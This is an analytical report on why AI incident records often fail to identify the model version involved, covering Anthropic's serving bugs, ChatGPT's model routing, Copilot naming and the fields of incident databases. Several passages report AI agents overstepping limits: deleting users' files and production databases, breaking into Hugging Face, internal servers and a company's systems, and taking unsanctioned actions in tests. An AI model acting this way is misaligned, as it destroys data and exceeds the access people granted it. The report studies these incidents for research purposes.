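The compiler bug was the hardest to find. The serving software discards very unlikely tokens before it samples the next one. To save time on Google's chips, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, so the software could discard the most probable token.

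Engineers had unknowingly hidden this problem in December 2024 with a workaround for a related fault, in which parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and ranked different tokens highest. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The resulting errors came and went depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution but never reproduced the bug there, so it does not know whether the bug had been giving Sonnet 4 customers faulty answers.

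Several obstacles slowed the diagnosis. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which made the faults harder to see in evaluations. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, including some they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change in load balancing.

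Anthropic disclosed the affected models in stages. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that the company first reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1. On the status page *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on 9 September and added Opus 3 on 12 September, five days before it published the full report. An incident record compiled on 10 September from Anthropic's own statements would have omitted Opus 3.

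### One instruction to Grok

Unlike the faults in the Claude cases, which made a working product worse at its job, a change to Grok's instructions produced the offending content itself. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reproduces xAI's statement on the incident. According to the statement, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies about "white genocide" in South Africa went on for several hours.

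People had asked Grok about topics such as baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorized'* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbot answers usually vary in wording and content, but Grok's made nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded them. xAI largely confirmed this nearly two days after the change.

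Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on 7 July to software that feeds the bot had restored obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and watching the effect. One line encouraged Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", and another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore tended to add hate speech to threads that already contained it.

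Elon Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the chatbot's antisemitic posts, so anyone going by the date could have blamed that change. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an employee or old code instead of its model. The evidence supports its explanation for May, because the behaviour started and stopped within hours and took the same form in unrelated conversations. The evidence for July is weaker. After the May incident, xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, but Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published history. Either the published prompts were incomplete or the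 instructions came from elsewhere in the system, so outsiders could not have found the cause by reading the published prompts.

### When a correct model name is enough

There is good evidence that a correct model name is enough for most purposes, and that the details of how a model is run matter mainly to engineers. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when Codex had to summarise a long conversation several times. A sampling bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Neither two months of prompt changes nor two stray newline characters in the description of the model's tools had contributed to the decline.

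Most configuration changes may well be like those newlines. For Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI, the misrouting affected fewer than four requests in a million, so the model name is correct for nearly all of that traffic. Differences between models can also matter more than configuration changes. When Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the change that introduced the idle-session bug, with the relevant code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Someone comparing models released years apart can probably ignore a 3% drop on one evaluation.

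The reply is much weaker for models that are close in ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources, which is more than the margin separating the leading models. Differences in published scores between closely ranked models may therefore partly reflect the machines used in the tests.

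Incident records add a problem of selection, because people report failures and not typical requests. Suppose that a share *q* of requests goes through a faulty configuration, and that a failure is *k* times as likely there as elsewhere. The faulty configuration then accounts for this share of all failures:

*qk* / (1 − *q* + *qk*)

If misrouted requests failed ten times as often as correctly routed ones (*k* = 10, an invented figure), they would account for about 7% of failures at the initial rate, when Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, they would account for about 66%. The model name would then be misleading for about two in three failures, even though it correctly described 84% of requests.

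The average matters even less for a single incident. If a database lists the Grok replies of May 2025 under the model that wrote them, an analyst will count them as failures at that model's capability level, even though the cause was a sentence an employee had added to the prompt. A more capable model might have followed the same instruction just as closely.

How much a more careful report would help depends on which layer changed. Claude Code users could have noted the program's version, their effort setting and whether they had taken a break, but Sonnet 4 users in August 2025 could not tell which server had answered them.

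## Several models behind one product name

In 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. OpenAI has deliberately moved ChatGPT messages between models since it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, sometimes because of their subject. A user who correctly reports the selected model can therefore still name one that did not write the answer. Microsoft's Copilot name creates a different problem because it covers dozens of products.

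### How the GPT-5 router chose a model

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the technical document that accompanied it, describes the models inside that system. The fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, took the harder ones. Each had a smaller mini version. Unless a paying user picked GPT-5 Thinking by hand, a message went through roughly these steps:

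1. The router assessed the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".
2. It chose gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking.
3. If the user had reached a usage limit, the mini version of that model answered instead.
4. The user received an answer from "GPT-5".

OpenAI also kept training the router, using data on when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to gpt-5-main one month and gpt-5-thinking the next, even if neither model had changed.

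The models behind the name also differed in ability. The system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, an earlier reasoning model. The two mini versions succeeded GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Incidents that a careful record would once have listed under four names could now all appear under "GPT-5".

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one model, as Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). After users complained, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users, fixed faults in the routing and raised usage limits. It also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto". According to The Decoder, users could now see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button.

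Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined the results, which could introduce subtle contradictions, but he could not confirm this. If he is right, some answers came from more than one model version. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, said outsiders do not know whether GPT-4 also used routing, so records from before August 2025 may have the same problem.

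### Sensitive messages that left GPT-4o

The GPT-5 router chose among GPT-5 models. On 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would soon also override some users' choice of model. When its system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to manipulate them.

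On 27 September users discovered that ChatGPT was already switching models. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing the system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The system decided message by message, and any switch was temporary. So if someone who had selected GPT-4o sent a message about suicide, another model could answer it, while GPT-4o answered the messages before and after. That one answer may be the most important in an investigation of harm.

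Turley's description was broader than the "acute distress" in the earlier announcement, and users found that the system reacted to ordinary messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges using technical data showing which model answered. A plain request to condense the last reply went to GPT-5. When the user praised the chatbot, called it by a pet name and made the same request, the message went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex is a pseudonymous user who chose the messages, so the analysis shows that harmless messages could trigger the switch but not how often they did. The Decoder reported that other users had similar results, and that a second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to handle prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

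On 3 October, OpenAI began rolling out the distress update to GPT-5 Instant and switched to sending sensitive messages to that model when the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o.

The date matters because the update changed the model a great deal. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. The new GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard for desired behaviour in 92% of cases, and the previous GPT-5 met it in 27%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the percentages do not measure performance in normal use. But they show that "GPT-5", like "GPT-4o" before it, covered versions that behaved very differently with people in distress.

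### What users could see

Someone who asked ChatGPT which model was active could record the wrong one. A user quoted OpenAI's help article on this in a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth*. According to the quoted text, ChatGPT generates a description of its own model like any other text, and the description may be wrong. The "source of truth" was a note under the reply that read "Used GPT-5".

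One participant in the thread complained that the mobile app did not show the note, and that on a computer it appeared only when the user hovered over a small information icon. In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported that the menu still displayed GPT-4o after GPT-5 had answered. In that case, a screenshot of the menu would be misleading evidence of which model wrote the reply.

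Diana's own complaint shows how routing can distort comparisons over time. She wrote that GPT-4o's fiction had become emotionally flat since about 9 October, and its score on her own scale had fallen from 14 out of 14 to 4. Her test prompt asked for a reflective, emotional passage about a character's guilt, which is the kind of message that might have triggered the switch. GPT-4o may have got worse, or she may have been unknowingly comparing it with GPT-5. She did not mention in her post whether the weaker replies carried the note.

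Users have also reported substitutions unrelated to sensitive topics. In the 2026 post *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick complained that GPT-5.4 Thinking had answered every message since 29 April, on all devices, although GPT-5.5 Thinking was selected. Support staff escalated the case but did not confirm the cause in the thread.

### Is safety routing justified?

The best evidence for safety routing is that GPT-5 handled difficult conversations better than GPT-4o did. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A company that knows one of its models answers suicidal users much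 better than another has a strong reason to switch those users to the better model, even if they would have preferred the other one.

OpenAI defined what counted as undesired, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. They reviewed the quality of single responses and did not test whether people came to less harm when ChatGPT switched models mid-conversation.

The false alarms that Lex found are hard to avoid because the messages OpenAI wants to catch are rare, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives. It estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (both figures are invented). Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so only about 4% of the flagged messages would show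 real signs. Switching models may therefore bring no safety benefit for most people whose messages OpenAI reroutes.

Critics found the switching patronising. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater". Some users in Diana's thread suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to save money, because GPT-5 was cheaper than GPT-4o in the API. That is weak evidence, since an API price does not show what a model costs to run.

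The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about switching, because OpenAI could have kept the safety routing and still displayed the responding model beside every message on every device. These labels would have reduced safety only slightly, and they would have let users, doctors and courts establish later which model had answered.

### How ChatGPT chooses a model now

OpenAI has since removed most automatic switching for difficult questions. It ended this for Free and Go users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September 2026, though it said ChatGPT could still switch Plus and Pro subscribers to another model for safety purposes. ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o, so users can no longer start a chat with that model and be moved to another.

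In August 2025, a change from a fast answer to a reasoned one usually meant a change from gpt-5-main to gpt-5-thinking. Now, for users who select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol powers every menu level from Instant to Extra High, so moving between those levels changes the reasoning effort but not the named model. The top level, Pro, uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

The table shows the arrangements in autumn 2026, as described in OpenAI's release notes and two help pages, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

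| Plan | Who chooses | Model when the user selects GPT-6 or the default | When the software may change the model or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | OpenAI sets the default; users can ask for more thinking | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's pages differ) | No automatic switch to reasoning since December 2025 |
| Plus | User | GPT-6 Sol | For safety, or after a usage limit |
| Pro | User | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | For safety, or after a usage limit |
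| Business | User, within the administrator's limits | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | Instant may think for longer, depending on a setting |
| Enterprise and Edu | User, within the administrator's limits | GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level | In workspaces set up for medical routing; older models may switch for safety or personal finance |

OpenAI's pages give conflicting information about which model Free and Go users get. On 7 October 2026 the release notes announced GPT-6 Luna for these users, but late that month the help page on GPT-6 still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. The help page may have been out of date, or the rollout may have been incomplete. An investigator who checked only one of these pages could easily attribute a free user's conversation to the wrong model generation.

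Usage limits can also switch a subscriber to an older generation of model. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro gets answers from GPT-5.6 Thinking. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the fallback for GPT-5.5 Instant. Fallback models serve people who have already sent many messages, so their users are not a random sample.

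With other features, the way ChatGPT answers depends on the content of the question. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has given "Fast answers" to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These answers don't use the person's memories or past chats. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice, which normally runs on GPT-Live, has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. A spoken conversation may therefore depend on two models even if the user never changes a setting.

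OpenAI gives Enterprise and Edu administrators a tool called Model Test, which lists the models a member can use and the settings that determine that access. It reflects the currently saved settings, so on its own it cannot show which model answered a message last month.

### Dozens of products called Copilot

ChatGPT is recognisable as one product even when several models serve it, but Microsoft uses the name Copilot for many different things. Bannerman (2026), in *How many products does Microsoft have named 'Copilot'?*, counted at least 75, including apps, features, platforms, a keyboard key and a category of laptops. He found no complete list, even on Microsoft's website, so he compiled one from product pages, launch announcements and marketing materials. The total had reached 80 by the time TechSpot (2026) reported on it.

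The count of 80 Copilots includes a keyboard key, so it overstates how many AI systems could be behind an incident. But it also includes Copilot Studio, a tool for building more Copilots, so the number of systems is not fixed. *Incident 1106* in the AI Incident Database lists "Copilot" among the systems involved, which therefore leaves the product uncertain. An investigator would have to identify the product before asking which model ran it and whether the user, an administrator or the software had chosen that model.

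Usage figures have the same problem. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. As Foley explains in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026), the figure leaves out consumer subscriptions to Copilot and some business subscribers who use Copilot Chat. Dividing all incidents logged under "Copilot" by 15 million would overstate the incident rate by an unknown amount, because the incidents would come from many products and the seats from only one.

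A description of where an incident happened may not identify which assistant was involved. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered ChatGPT in a sidebar in Microsoft Word, as it already did in Excel and PowerPoint. A worker who blames "the AI in Word" for a false figure could mean Microsoft's assistant or OpenAI's.

### Why routing by topic misleads comparisons

Even a perfect log of which model answered each message would not make the models' incident rates comparable. If a company sends its riskiest messages to its safest model, that model will tend to have more incidents per message than the others. The same problem occurs in medicine, where a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients can appear to increase the risk of death. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

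Suppose model G causes 50 harms per million sensitive messages and model S causes 20, while either model causes 1 harm per million ordinary messages. The company receives 1 million sensitive messages and 9 million ordinary ones.

| Arrangement | Messages | Harms | Harms per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With routing: S answers the sensitive messages | 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| With routing: G answers the ordinary messages | 9 million | 9 | 1 |
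| Without routing: G answers everything | 10 million | 59 | 5.9 |

S causes 60% fewer harms than G on the same sensitive messages, and routing has cut the company's total harms from 59 to 29. But S's incident rate under routing is 20 times G's, so an analyst who compared the two models by their incident rates would recommend withdrawing S, which would double the harm.

Comparing G with its own past is also misleading. Its rate falls from 5.9 to 1 per million on the day the routing starts because the company stops sending it the difficult messages. G seems to have improved greatly, even though nobody has changed its weights.

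If records list the model the user selected instead of the one that answered, the error is reversed. If everyone in the example had selected G, all 29 harms would appear under G, at 2.9 per million, and none under S. This could happen with the ChatGPT cases of autumn 2025 if users reported the model shown in the menu.

The rates also depend on how well the router detects sensitive messages. Suppose it misses 10% of them and wrongly sends 1 million ordinary messages to S. S now causes 19 harms in 1.9 million messages, or 10 per million, which is half its previous rate. G causes 13 harms in 8.1 million messages, or about 1.6 per million. S appears safer, even though total harms have risen from 29 to 32 because some sensitive messages now go to G.

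A fair comparison has to hold the type of message constant. The company could publish harms and message counts for each model and topic. It could also randomly assign similar messages to the models, though few people would accept this for suicidal users once one model was known to be safer. A third option is to test both models on the same kinds of difficult conversation, as OpenAI's clinicians did. This avoids the bias from routing, but it measures the quality of answers rather than how often people come to harm.

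The bias also arises when a router chooses a model by question difficulty. The GPT-5 router sent harder questions to gpt-5-thinking, so that model could have failed more often than gpt-5-main even if it was better at every type of question. In incident records, this would look like evidence that more capable models fail more often.

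## What incident databases record about the system involved

Details about the model behind an incident can be lost at several points before the incident is entered in a public database. Some never reach the journalist, and more are lost when an editor condenses several articles into one short entry.

### Two events and their records

The AI Incident Database's record of Adam Raine's death includes several news reports. The New York Times named ChatGPT in its headline, and the BBC named it in its opening sentence. The database's editor used the more specific name "ChatGPT-4o" in the summary, and the record has tags for both GPT-4o and ChatGPT. The model name probably came from the lawsuit or from later in one of the articles.

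Apart from the date of his death, the record has only approximate dates from an editor's note, beginning with his first use of the model in late 2024. These are too imprecise to identify which version produced any one message in the conversations. His parents sued on 26 August 2025, 137 days after he died. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5, so a reporter who put the same questions to ChatGPT would probably have been testing a different model.

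The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory on 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. He named the model in his post. The name also appears in news reports and in the title of *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database. Because the model was one day old, the name and date together leave few versions that could have been involved.

According to the record's summary, Shumer's agent ran in the high-autonomy "Ultra" mode of OpenAI's Codex, but none of the record's seven system tags identifies the mode. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said such deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox (a restricted area for the program to work in) or automatic review. In those cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the system's shortcut to the user's home folder and deleted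 the folder itself by mistake. The record's summary omits these access settings, and the database has no field for them. An analyst who filters by tag can therefore find the model but not the settings under which, by OpenAI's account, it deleted files most often.

### What the editors' guide asks for

In the guide that Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, each record has four main fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people or things harmed, and the "Implicated Systems". Editors fill all four with tags from one shared list, which includes companies, people, products, models and broad categories. In the systems field, they should enter the specific product or model, if known, and a category that makes the record comparable with others. For ChatGPT, the guide's example categories are "Large language models" and "Chatbots".

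The guide provides no separate field for a version, a system prompt or a reasoning setting, but an editor could enter a version as a tag. The database's record of job fraud by North Korean IT workers has separate tags for versions 3 and 4 of the OtterCookie malware. An editor could tag a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 in the same way if a source named it.

The broad categories help people find related records but are almost useless for identifying a model. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI large language models* page lists a school shooting in Canada, a break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI platform Hugging Face, and the trauma of Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for ChatGPT's safety systems. These events date from 2021 to 2026, and the harm in the Kenyan case did not come from a model's output.

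Editors may tag only what a source establishes. Atherton and McGregor warn them not to infer a model or developer from corporate relationships, or a developer from how common its products are. An editor should therefore not tag a ChatGPT incident from early 2025 with GPT-4o just because that was the default model at the time. This rule leaves many records without a model name, but it is probably right. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 answered some messages from people who had selected GPT-4o, and an editor's guess would have hidden the uncertainty about which model responded.

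A missing model name is hard to interpret because the guide discourages routine "Unknown" tags. The source may not have named the model, the editor may have overlooked the name, or the name may have become public later without anyone updating the record. Editors can use the guide's template to note that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer, but the note is optional.

Older records are likely to have more gaps. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it already had more than 750 incidents. Under the current guide, editors should give new incidents a specific system tag and a category whenever the evidence supports them. Editors who change an old record for another reason do not have to research its missing system tags, but they may add them when the evidence is already clear or as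 part of a planned audit. Model names could therefore become more common in the database simply because editors now enter them more consistently.

Cleaning up old records also changes the counts. An earlier copy of the Raine record lists GPT-4o and ChatGPT alongside OpenAI as developers and deployers of the system. By 3 December 2026, the database's GPT-4o page counted the case only under implicated systems, where products belong according to the guide. Atherton and McGregor point out that merging or renaming tags can change totals without any new incident, and ask researchers to state the date of the data they used.

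### When two events involve "the same system"

The database groups some repeated events under the first reported case as "variants" instead of listing them separately. A variant is a distinct event that involves the same intelligent system and substantially similar causes and harms. If the system is unknown in either event, the guide recommends linking the two records instead.

The guide does not specify whether a system remains the same after an update. Suppose ChatGPT encouraged one user's delusion on 26 April 2025 and another's on 6 May, with similar consequences. The product and the public model name were the same on both dates, but OpenAI had replaced the weights in between. An editor who goes by the name could treat the second event as a variant of the first, but one who requires the same model version could not, and would seldom have enough information to call any two chatbot cases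 variants. The number of separate incidents in the database therefore depends on which rule its editors use.

Editors can also record similar events separately when the product and model match. Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had damaged his production database, the live data his software depended on. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a screenshot showed output from the model stating that it had run destructive tests by mistake. The AI Incident Database lists this case separately as incident 1672 and links it to Shumer's as a similar incident. The separate listing fits the guide because the mechanisms differed.

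The guide normally excludes "routine downtime, degraded performance, or ordinary customer inconvenience" unless it has meaningful consequences, so the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 would not qualify in itself, although a specific loss it caused might. The rule makes sense for an archive of harm, since a fault can annoy thousands of people without injuring anyone. But it leaves out some of the best-documented changes to AI products. Anthropic published the dates, models and causes of the Claude Code faults, whereas the records of people who died after using ChatGPT often identify the system only by product name.

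Atherton and McGregor warn in section 11.4 of the guide that a product can change substantially under the same brand name, so analysts should not assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with that name in 2026. Such changes can happen much faster than the four-year example suggests, as they did with GPT-4o and Claude Code.

### The OECD and MIT collections

The OECD's incident monitor contains AI-written summaries of news coverage. Its entry on ChatGPT and mental health crises lists AI principles, industries, affected groups, types of harm, a business function and the system's task. It has no separate line for the developer, model or version, although the OECD's reporting framework includes the system's name and version as optional details.

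The monitor's text can still be quite specific. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names both Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor, the coding tool through which the company used the model. Naming both is more useful than naming either alone because Cursor supplied the harness. Readers can search the text for these details, but they cannot filter entries by model if the database has no model field.

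An entry may also identify the system less specifically in one place than in another. The title of OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) names a model family, while the explanation below it names GPT-5.6 Sol. The entry covers reports from several developers, so it also combines cases that the AI Incident Database records separately.

The OECD monitor's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. The title and summary of the AI Incident Database's record, number 1604, refer to OpenAI's models without naming any. Anyone who needs to identify a model should therefore check both collections.

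According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. It does not collect its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the reports by severity of harm, legal risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, domain of risk and subdomain. These five classifications do not include the model or version involved.

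| Collection | Developer | Product or model | Version and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Separate field | Tags in the systems field | No separate field, but a version could be a tag |
| OECD monitor | Sometimes in the text | Sometimes in the text | Sometimes partly in the text |
| MIT tracker | Shown in a separate view | Not one of the five classifications | Not one of the five classifications |

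*Alleged Developers*, an older, undated page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of incidents. Someone who knows the exact model will nearly always know who made it, so even perfect research into the records that name a developer could probably identify a version in only a little over half of incidents.

The gap may differ by kind of AI. In a later analysis, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The victim of a voice-cloning scam usually cannot tell which tool the scammer used, whereas someone harmed by ChatGPT's advice knows the product. The overall figure may therefore overstate the gap for chatbots, although knowing that OpenAI made ChatGPT does not identify the version.

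The tracker's classifications cannot make up for details missing from the original reports. In MIT's pilot study, two experts classified ten incidents using only the reports. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts differ this much on how serious a harm was, they are unlikely to identify a silent update that none of the same reports mentions.

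The tracker's results also depend on which model version classifies the incidents. MIT had been using Claude Sonnet 4, but Opus 4.6 performed better in the pilot after the team revised its instructions. MIT plans to reclassify the full set with an updated model and instructions, which avoids mixing the two classifiers' results. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change will still need to know which model produced them.

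### How many ChatGPT records name a model?

The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page lists incidents with that tag and the other tags they share. The table comes from a count of distinct incident numbers in a copy stored on 30 November 2026.

| Records with the ChatGPT tag | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records counted | 81 | 100% |
| Also tagged with an OpenAI language model, such as GPT-4o | At least 8 | At least 10% |
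| Tagged with a dated model version | None found | – |
| With an OpenAI language model in the title | 1 | 1% |

The eight records with a model name are numbers 339, 561, 677, 729, 968, 1106, 1192 and 1783. The model tag for 1783 comes from the AI Incident Database's GPT-4o page, stored on 3 December. Other records may also have one, because the ChatGPT page shows at most two incidents for each role of a related tag.

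The count also under-represents recent records because it covers only the first 62% of the page's text, which runs roughly from tags on older incidents to tags on newer ones. The GPT-4o page has five further records, numbered between 1387 and 1818. If all five also have the ChatGPT tag, the share with a model name rises to 13 of 86, or 15%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but most ChatGPT records still appear to lack a model name.

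Some of these names do not identify a model that gave a harmful answer. Incident 561 is about a lawsuit over the use of private information in training, and incident 729 is about spam in GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Incident 1106 covers several people, and its tags do not show who used which model.

Incidents with more news coverage do not necessarily have records that name the model version. The record of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has 47 reports attached, and that of the school shooting in British Columbia has 45, yet both summaries name only ChatGPT. Shumer's record has four reports and names GPT-5.6 Sol. Dozens of articles may all rely on the same court papers or company statement, and they cannot supply a version that the original source left out.

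### Who supplies the model name

Reports of coding incidents and companies' own disclosures probably name the model more often than reports of consumer chat cases do. People who use coding tools often choose a model by name, and companies know which models they are testing, so both can report the name. Many ChatGPT users never choose a model, and if they die, their relatives may have to reconstruct what happened from old conversations.

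Eight other records, about coding tools, agents and evaluations, allow a rough comparison:

- Four have a model name in the title. They are the two GPT-5.6 Sol records and two listed by the AI Incident Database: number 1627, in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's systems during a test, and number 1642, in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 removed someone from a gym's waiting list.
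- Number 1633 has no model name in its title, but the AI Incident Database summary names both models involved in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other model was GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Three have no model name in the title: number 1542, about an agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's emails, number 1604, about Hugging Face, and number 1803, about an OpenAI research agent that broke into an internal server.

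Half of these eight titles name a model, compared with one of the 81 ChatGPT titles. That supports the hypothesis, but the comparison is far from fair. The eight records are not a random sample, and a search is more likely to find records that name a model. The ChatGPT page contains only records that an editor tagged with a product name.

The evidence is weaker for companies' disclosures than for coding tools. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in and must have known which models it was testing, but the database's title and summary for the incident don't name them. When a company knows which model was involved, the name gets into the record only if the company publishes it and the editor includes it.

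Lawsuits probably also make the gravest harms overrepresented among chat cases that name a model. Lawyers have a reason to name the model because they have to explain what was wrong with the product, and families are more likely to sue after a death than after a minor factual error. Of the 11 or more records on the GPT-4o page, at least four concern people whose families or lawyers sued OpenAI: Adam Raine, Michael Lines, Austin Gordon in Colorado and a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. GPT-4o may have been unusually dangerous, but lawsuits would make it prominent in these records even if other models had caused just as many harms of a less serious kind.

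Leaving out records without a model name would distort the sample if some kinds of incident are more likely than others to be recorded with one. In an invented example, a model is involved in 100 coding incidents and 100 chat incidents, and 60% of the coding records but only 10% of the chat records include its name. An analyst who keeps only those records will have 60 coding incidents and 10 chat incidents. Coding will appear to account for 86% of the model's failures instead of half, which would also distort any comparison with a model people use mainly for chat.

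Researchers could test the hypothesis properly with the complete database, which the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to. They could take every language-model incident added since the October 2026 guide, so that older editing practices do not affect the result, and sort them into coding-tool cases, disclosures by companies or evaluators, lawsuits and other chat cases. They would then check each incident's attached reports, summary and tags for a model name. The hypothesis would be wrong if reports on ordinary chat cases named the model as often as reports on coding cases. If the names were in the reports but not in the tags, editors could fill many of the gaps without new information from the companies.

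## How missing version data distorts a trend of failures against capability

Most incident records omit the model version, so anyone relating failures to capability usually has to start from incident counts by product name. The trend in these counts can run in the wrong direction even when every incident is real and every product name is correct.

### Exposure times rate

If a product name covers several model versions, the expected number of incidents is each version's exposure multiplied by its incident rate, added up over all versions:

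*N* = *E*₁*r*₁ + *E*₂*r*₂ + *E*₃*r*₃ + …

Here *E*₁ is how much people used version 1, and *r*₁ is the number of incidents per unit of use. Changing the configuration can also change the rate, so strictly each term applies to one version in one configuration.

A count by product name gives only the total, *N*. If the company publishes total use, an analyst can also calculate the product's failure rate, which is the average of the versions' rates weighted by use. Neither figure shows each version's use or failure rate. *N* can rise because people use the product more, because they move to a worse version, or because one version gets worse.

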